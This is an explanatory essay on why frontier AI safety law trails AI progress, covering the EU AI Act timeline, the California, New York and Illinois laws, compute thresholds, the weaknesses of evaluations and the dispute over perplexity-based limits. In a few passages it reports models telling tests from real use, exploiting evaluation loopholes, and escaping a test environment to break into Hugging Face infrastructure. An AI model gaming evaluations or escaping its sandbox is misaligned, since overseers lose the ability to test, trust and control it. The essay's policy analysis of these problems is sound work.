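# Why AI safety regulation lags behind AI progress

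## What it means for AI law to lag, and how far behind it is

AI safety regulation is law meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Since 2023, much of the debate has been about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on them. The laws came late in that hundreds of millions of people were using the models before the EU or any state could fine a developer for neglecting the models' risks.

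Writers on the subject attribute the delay to poor scientific understanding of the models, knowledge that developers have and governments lack, competition between companies and between countries, lobbying, and a public that favours regulation but seldom votes on the basis of it. Judging these causes requires some idea of what the delay consists of and how long it is.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text, images and computer code. Frontier AI is the most advanced general-purpose AI, so the models that count as frontier change as new ones are released. This is awkward for lawmakers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal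 Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that they want to single out a few models that could cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and that too broad a definition also burdens fairly harmless models. Several of the leading companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but it usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The frontier AI laws passed so far don't use the term, and mostly identify models by the computing power used to train them.

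The harms are of three kinds. Misuse means that a person uses a model to do damage, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Accidents are unintended failures, such as when a model gives false information or botches a task people rely on. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues count loss of control among malfunctions, and they add systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. The risk of misuse led several developers to release models with extra safeguards in 2025, because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

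California's frontier law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harms one child, or a hiring tool that discriminates, is not covered by this definition but falls under other laws.

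### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The complaint that law trails technology is much older than modern AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave it a standard form in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that technologies develop at an accelerating pace while the legal means of overseeing them are, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked, regulations become rigid and courts take years. This mismatch, called the pacing problem, leaves some issues under obsolete rules and others without any meaningful rules.

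One of his examples, from the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), concerns air pollution. The US Congress tied the deadlines for cleaning up smog to a particular ozone standard. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically as the science improved. Congress didn't specify what would happen to the deadlines when the standard changed, so enforcing them unaltered would become absurd. This problem was easy to foresee, but the drafters assumed that scientific knowledge would stay as it was when they wrote the law.

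Marchant's evidence that legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed concerns the law itself, but his evidence that technology has sped up consists largely of growth curves for computing power, DNA sequencing, internet connections and nanotechnology patents. Such curves measure capacity, and doubling capacity need not double the number of new legal problems. The speed at which people adopt a technology is probably a better guide to how soon the law will be needed, and adoption has become much faster. *The EU's Pacing Problem*, a 2023 Verfassungsblog essay by Tekla Emborg, reports that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years, and ChatGPT two months.

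A faster legislature would still face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology has become entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Studying a young technology in advance can reduce ignorance of its effects only so far. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that such a technology has no settled form, and that its effects show only once companies have built it into products, sold it widely and tied it into social and economic life. That entrenchment comes partly from habit and investment, and partly from politics. *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Margan's article for actuaries, describes companies that deliberately enter a legally doubtful business, grow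 quickly, and then use their customers as a lobby against any ban. Uber is the usual example.

The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma call for different remedies, although some writers treat the dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem. Marchant proposed quicker and more flexible procedures, such as expedited rulemaking, laws that expire unless lawmakers renew them, compulsory reviews, specialised courts, and broad principles in place of detailed rules. Speed alone does little to solve Collingridge's problem, because a legislature that acts sooner acts on less knowledge. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could easily reverse, which meant technologies that grow in small steps and stay flexible enough for people to correct their mistakes. Frontier AI fits this advice poorly because companies train models in single large runs, and a developer that has published a model's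 weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can then copy) cannot take them back.

### Six stages between a new capability and an enforceable rule

Regulatory lag is the time between the appearance of a capability or risk and the first enforceable rule that addresses it. In that time, a government goes through at least six stages, which can overlap: recognition, drafting, passage, technical standards, entry into force and enforcement. Different problems stall each stage, so the total lag doesn't show what caused the delay.

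Recognition requires an official or legislator to notice a capability and see it as a matter for law. Regulators often delay this step on purpose. They want hard evidence that a technology's risks are real and that it will last, since writing rules for a short-lived technology would be wasted effort. Margan calls this a planned and constructive lag, and counts it among the "positive causes" of the pacing problem. The volume of proposals also makes recognition harder. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes American legislators facing hundreds of AI bills and competing expert testimony, with no standard method for comparing them.

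Drafters must define what a rule covers, and a detailed definition can fix early assumptions in law. Margan notes that AI can change so much while regulators write that a rule is irrelevant by the time it comes into force. AI is also used in cars, medical devices and factories, each with its own regulator, and the agencies cause further delay because they have to settle who is responsible before they can write anything together. An American agency may spend months or years on the first draft of a rule, then publish it for comment, revise it and publish it again.

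A bill can fail outright, which usually delays legislation by a year or more. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the state's first frontier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the state bills that followed emphasized transparency more and liability less. A bill can also wait months for a signature after it passes. New York's legislature approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December.

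Statutes tend to use general words such as "adequate" or "appropriate", so engineers also need technical standards that specify which tests and documents will satisfy them. Standards bodies write these by consensus among many companies and countries, which is slow. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Meserole complained that an international standard on managing AI risk had taken four to five years, which was far too long. At that speed, a standard begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would appear between late 2026 and late 2027.

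The delay before a law takes effect is mostly deliberate. Legislators give companies time to prepare, and more time for heavier duties. Illinois enacted its frontier AI law in July 2026, but the audits that make it stricter than earlier ones do not begin until 2028.

Finally, enforcement needs an authority with legal powers, staff who understand the models, and a way of learning that something has gone wrong. Legislators sometimes bring duties into force before the powers to enforce them, so for a while nobody can make companies comply. Court challenges can delay enforcement further.

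### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act shows the stages best because it went through all of them and ChatGPT was released partway through. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as judging job applicants or assessing whether an offender will reoffend. As Verfassungsblog notes, it did not define general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model could draft a love letter or a computer virus, so it had no single intended use to sort it by.

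National governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, were already adding provisions on general-purpose systems to the draft AI Act in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Council's text of 6 December 2022, agreed days after the release, still left the Commission to specify the duties later. Parliament wrote duties for "foundation models" into its own version in June 2023, and negotiators argued over them until the last days of the talks that December.

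| Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 19 before |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 0 |
| Negotiators agree on the Act, including duties for general-purpose models | 9 December 2023 | 12 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
| Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose models | 10 July 2025 | 31 |
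| Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 44 |

Legislators planned more than half of the delay shown in the table, which does not support the view that they were indecisive. Once ChatGPT had made the gap in the draft obvious, the EU took about a year to agree on rules for a kind of product that the original proposal had not covered. Formal approval, translation and publication took another eight months. The remaining 24 months came after the Act was already law. Legislators gave companies and the Commission the first year to prepare. In the second year, the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

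The legislators had reasons for the wait. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the Act puts four broadly worded duties on the developers of the most powerful models: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. The legislators left the detail to a voluntary code of practice because the technology was so new. Outside experts drafted the code with companies and civil society groups. The Act called for it by 2 May 2025, but it came out ten weeks late, leaving developers 23 days to study it before the duties began.

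In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but they missed the date. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It cited the missing standards as a main reason. These duties concern uses of AI, and the postponement did not change the timetable for frontier models, but it shows how one late stage can hold up a law that has already passed.

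The legislators also tried to make the Act quicker to update. An ordinary amendment would need a new proposal and the consent of both Parliament and Council. In 2023 they debated an alternative, described on Verfassungsblog, that would let the Commission change the list of high-risk uses by itself, subject to a veto by either body. Emborg favoured wide powers of this kind but acknowledged that they would weaken democratic legitimacy, since rules could then change without an active vote of elected representatives. The final Act went some way in this direction for frontier models by letting the Commission's AI Office designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the model falls below the Act's threshold of training computation.

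The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. The Next Web reported that month that these include the power to evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How far AI moved in the meantime

How far the law falls behind in a given number of months depends on how fast AI improves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. A statistical model jointly estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI model, so even models that never took the same test can be ranked together. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025,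 a score of 150. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The trend adds up to about 27 points over the 23 months from September 2024, the month after the AI Act entered into force, to when the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. That is rather more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Legislators settled the text with the models of 2023 in mind, and the Commission now applies it to much more capable systems.

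The comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things. The size of a point on the index is arbitrary, and Epoch could have set the two reference models 200 points apart without AI having progressed any faster. The index also averages over many abilities, most of them harmless, such as mathematics, while safety laws target a few dangerous ones that may rise faster or slower than the average. It covers only models that Epoch can test, which leaves out the stronger ones that companies use internally before release. Legal change comes in jumps. The EU's rules were no more enforceable in July 2026 than a year earlier, then became fully enforceable in August. Some rules also last longer than others. A broad duty to assess risks can stay useful through 27 points of progress, whereas a list of forbidden techniques might not last through five. The index therefore measures how much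 AI changed during the wait, but not how out of date the rules are.

The 44-month figure depends on the choice of start and end dates too. Counting from June 2020, when OpenAI opened its earlier model GPT-3 to outside developers, the EU's lag exceeds six years. Counting from ChatGPT's release to when the duties began to apply, before regulators could enforce them, the lag is 32 months. The lag also varies by jurisdiction. China's rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, though they deal largely with content and data and very little with catastrophic risk. By the same measure as the 44-month figure, California took 37 months, seven fewer than the EU.

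### The frontier laws of December 2026

California's second attempt, SB 53, moved quickly. It entered the state Senate on 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September, according to Plural's legislative tracker entry, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The bill went from introduction to binding law in less than a year, or perhaps 14 points of progress on Epoch's index. But SB 53 followed a year of argument over the vetoed bill and required much less of companies, so its speed doesn't prove that a legislature can keep up whenever it likes.

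The main duties in California's AI safety law fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a threshold of training computation. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. They must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and any incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law*, which also observes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claimed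 to do.

New York and Illinois followed the same pattern. New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue and computation limits, so in practice it applies to a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the same 72-hour deadline for SB 315.

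Illinois adds an outside check. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies the state's law as the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars any financial interest between auditor and developer beyond the fee and forbids tying the fee to the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report.

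| Jurisdiction | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | In force since August 2024; enforceable against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure models |
| California: SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish transparency reports; report incidents within 15 days |
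| New York: RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in New York, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| United States: federal | No frontier AI statute | None by statute |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the laws' emphasis on disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The argument has some merit, because a developer that must follow its own published framework and review it every year can adapt to a new danger without waiting for a legislature. But this approach shortens the lag partly by requiring less of developers. A company can satisfy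 the main duty by faithfully following a weak framework. If the rule that matters is a binding limit on risk, the states still lag, because none of the three laws sets one.

Even updating the statute's definitions will take another bill. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of "frontier model", but it cannot make the change itself.

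The United States still has no federal law on frontier AI, so the length of the federal lag is not yet known. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress has since stalled on its own legislation, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to pressure states whose AI laws conflict with national policy, and an order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for government access to new models. The nearest thing to a federal frontier law is the "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*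 says the draft would essentially make the three states' regime national.

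## Why it is hard to write rules for systems that are poorly understood

A drink-driving law has four parts: it covers anyone who drives on a public road, the police have a breathalyser, the statute sets an alcohol limit, and drivers over the limit lose their licences. A binding safety limit for frontier AI would likewise need a trigger that determines which models it covers, a test, a pass mark and a remedy. The laws passed so far have triggers and fines, but they mostly let developers choose their own tests and decide what counts as passing. Politics is part of the reason, but even a legislature determined to set these requirements itself would get limited help from researchers, who do not yet know which tests and pass marks to recommend.

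### Which models the rule covers

The EU and the American states identify frontier models mainly by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

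Developers can estimate the figure before training starts. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) by some value and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the network to find out how to correct each parameter takes about four more. That gives the usual estimate:

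C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number of parameters used per token.

A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens of text, has an estimated training compute of 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 4% below the EU's threshold. Training it on another 400 billion tokens would put it over the threshold, although nobody would expect 5% more text to make it noticeably more dangerous. The same model would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

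The objection that the threshold is arbitrary is weak, because every numerical limit has an arbitrary edge, including speed limits. Computation also has advantages as a trigger, since it is fairly easy to measure, developers know it early, and it is so expensive that the duties fall on rich companies. The more serious objection is that computation has become an imprecise guide to what a model can do.

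One reason is that developers can now improve a model's performance by using more computation when it responds to users. The model generates a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues call this inference-time scaling and report particularly large gains from it in mathematics, software engineering and science. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses two charts OpenAI used to introduce its reasoning model o1 in 2024. In the charts, the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest rises with computation during both training and use, but only training computation counts towards a legal threshold.

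The count leaves out the computation a model does when it answers a question. For the example model, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 4 × 10¹¹ in total. A 500-token answer therefore takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one gets wrong, but the model's legal total stays at 9.6 × 10²⁴. California counts reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, but not computation during use.

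Better training methods have further weakened the link between training computation and capability. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Some used considerably less, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied there that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to exceed 10²⁶ operations. Even so, California's definition of a frontier model seems to miss several models that were at the frontier. McCandlish is unlikely to underrate computation, since he and Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020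 paper that popularised the 6ND estimate, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

An incident in July 2026 showed why it matters where a law sets its compute threshold. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says the Act required OpenAI to report this. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's government considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish attributed this gap to the law's 10²⁶ compute threshold, but that may not be the whole explanation, because SB 53's definition of a critical incident also depends largely on the harm done.

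Anthropic has proposed a compute threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, and McCandlish expects it to burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a bill with this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including start-ups far from the frontier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Both men have a point. As methods improve, dangerous abilities appear in models below any fixed threshold, and as computing gets cheaper, more ordinary companies exceed it. Regulators can keep moving the threshold, but they need a test to learn what they really want to know, which is what a model can do.

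### What a test result is worth

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which quickly become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, came out in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Guessing would earn 25%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the score. If a law had named MMLU as its official test in 2020, the test would have been nearly useless five years later. The EU took about that long to go from proposing the AI Act to enforcing it against general-purpose models.

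MMLU would have measured the wrong thing anyway, because California's definition of catastrophic risk concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A multiple-choice exam can test whether a model knows what is in a virology textbook, but not how much it would help a novice grow a virus in a laboratory. Differences between scores are also hard to interpret. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A regulator choosing between 70% and 75% as the limit would need to know whether the extra five points reflect a trivial improvement or a huge one.

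Test results can also be a poor guide to how well AI works in practice. In a randomised trial in 2025, the research group METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks on their own projects when they could use AI, although the same models did well on programming benchmarks. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved so much since then that the 19% figure has little bearing on today's systems, but neither the benchmarks nor the programmers' impressions had predicted the slowdown. This is partly because AI ability is uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that answer expert science questions yet fail to count the objects in a picture, so a high average score can hide failures that matter greatly in practice.

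Better and more realistic tests would partly solve these problems, but models that react to being tested are harder to deal with. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A car crumples in a crash test as it would on the road, but if a model behaves well mainly when its input looks like a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

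Outside testers sometimes cannot be sure which model they are testing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to a weaker model as a safeguard. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Developers know more about such behavior than outsiders do, but they publish only some of what they know.

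Models can also fail in ways that no one thought to test for. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a danger the evaluation was not meant to measure. Testers work from a list of things that might go wrong, and a general-purpose model can do so many things that the list is always incomplete. Measurement does not seem to be catching up, either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

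### Why nobody can put a number on the risk

Regulators of other dangerous technologies can sometimes set a limit on the probability of failure. In aviation, American and European authorities expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate this rate without flying a billion hours, because they know from tests and service records how often each pump or sensor fails, and from the design how the failures combine. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

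No one can do this calculation for a frontier model, because the model has no parts with known functions and failure rates. It has billions of parameters, which the training process set without anyone deciding what each should do. Interpretability researchers try to find out what patterns in a model's internal numbers represent and how they lead to its output. They can trace some behaviours this way, but they cannot use a frontier model's parameters to list the inputs that would make it do something catastrophic, or to work out how often those inputs will come up.

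When no one can explain how a model works, trials are the only evidence that it is safe, and showing that failures are rare takes a very large number of trials. Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each use, independently. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% shows that, after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that p is below roughly 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than once in a billion uses would therefore take about three billion trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, including use by people who are trying to make the model fail. Adding a second copy of the model as a check helps less than adding a second pump to a mechanical system, because both copies have the same parameters and the same input may defeat both.

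Even aviation authorities do not ask for a failure probability for aircraft software, because nobody knows how to calculate a credible one. They ask the manufacturer to follow a strict development process instead. For the most critical software, that process requires engineers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, and each requirement to code. Frontier AI developers have no equivalent way to trace a model's parameters to requirements.

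### The dispute over a pass mark

In late 2026 the two leading American developers argued in public about which number a limit on AI could use. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "Perplexity and Intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed agreed limits with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal was for a promise among companies, but a law that capped capability would need a similar measure.

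Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers give the model a passage it has never seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of −log p is the log-perplexity, also called loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the model at 0.76.

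The measure covers everything that people write about, and models have not yet reached the kind of ceiling on it that ended MMLU's usefulness. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, grants that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

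To choose a limit, though, someone has to know which capabilities appear at which score. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but Pachocki did not propose a first limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted where on the scale each capability would appear. The objection seems right. The score falls smoothly, but people find out only afterwards at which scores the capabilities that worry legislators appear. Benchmark scores present the same difficulty.

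Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses much of what makes models capable, since it does not register reinforcement learning. The figures that Kaplan used, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, come from OpenAI's models and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

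| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o, about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, yet their losses are almost the same. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. A safety limit needs to reflect the most a model can do, but Kaplan interprets loss as a rough guide to the least a model can do and a poor guide to the most.

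Kaplan also argued that loss is easy to game. A company wants a good score on most tests, which takes some ability, but under a limit on loss it would want a bad one. A developer can make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Developers can game other indexes too, but doing so hurts them more. Finally, if a rule limits only pretraining, developers will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

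In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect for a limit on a single number. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, and companies might put far more effort into the kinds of improvement that a cap still allowed.

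The proposal also has technical problems. Companies measure loss on their own data and divide text into tokens in their own ways, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not comparable to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. A common test set could fix this if the companies kept it out of their training data. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also proves that if a compact model of the usual design predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly with very low perplexity. The paper shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models, because a more confident new model is selected only if its accuracy rises correspondingly. The proof establishes only that such cases exist, so it is a weaker objection to the proposal than Kaplan's table.

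Kaplan nevertheless considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training computation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*). Perplexity may therefore be more useful for triggering further scrutiny than for deciding whether a model passes. Instead of a single cap, Kaplan suggested combining a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors inside the companies to check the numbers. This combination covers more of what matters, but it brings back the problems with evaluations, particularly if a model can recognise when it is being tested for evading monitoring.

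### Putting recursive self-improvement into a statute

Kaplan wants a measure mainly to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Recursive self-improvement usually means AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes it as the point "when AI fully automates AI R&D". That definition is clear enough for discussion, but a poor trigger for a legal duty. Developers automate research gradually, and a rule that applied only after full automation would take effect when there might be no people left in the process to comply with it.

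Drafters could set a lower threshold, such as AI doing half of the research, but they would have to define how to measure half. AI might write nearly all the code while people choose every experiment. It might do half the working hours and account for a small part of the progress, or the reverse. Each measure gives a different date for reaching the threshold, and a company could affect most of these measures by reorganising its staff. Faster progress alone would not show that the threshold had been reached, since better chips or more money would also produce it.

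A bill introduced in California in December 2026, SB 27, tries to avoid the need to define self-improvement by restricting things that are easier to observe. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, describe two of these restrictions in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). The bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may spend on frontier research and development. It would also make them wait for a period after last changing a model's parameters before using the model to automate that research. A regulator could enforce both restrictions without deciding whether self-improvement was under way, but would still have to distinguish frontier research from product improvement and safety testing. Companies would have good reason to label their frontier research as one of the other two.

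### What to do with a model that fails

When a car fails a safety test, the manufacturer finds and replaces the faulty part. When an AI model fails, its developer can train it further to suppress the bad behaviour, add filters, restrict who may use it, or withhold it. Further training is the most commercially attractive of these remedies and the hardest to verify, because the same evaluation can give a clean result whether the model has lost the tendency or still shows it in situations unlike the test. Filters leave the underlying ability in place and work only if nobody finds a way round them.

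Withholding a model works even if nobody understands it, provided that the developer has not already published the parameters. But a regulator that blocks a model has to say what would lift the block. Pachocki's proposal ties progress beyond each limit to people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, so someone would also have to decide how much understanding is enough. There is no accepted scale for measuring this. Without stated conditions for lifting it, a block might last indefinitely, or until the company's lawyers or a change of government ended it.

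### Regulating without full understanding

Governments have often regulated things that scientists did not yet understand well. The US Congress required pressure tests for steamboat boilers in 1852, while engineers were still arguing about why boilers exploded. The Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and psychiatrists still debate how it works. Waiting for a full explanation would have long delayed both decisions.

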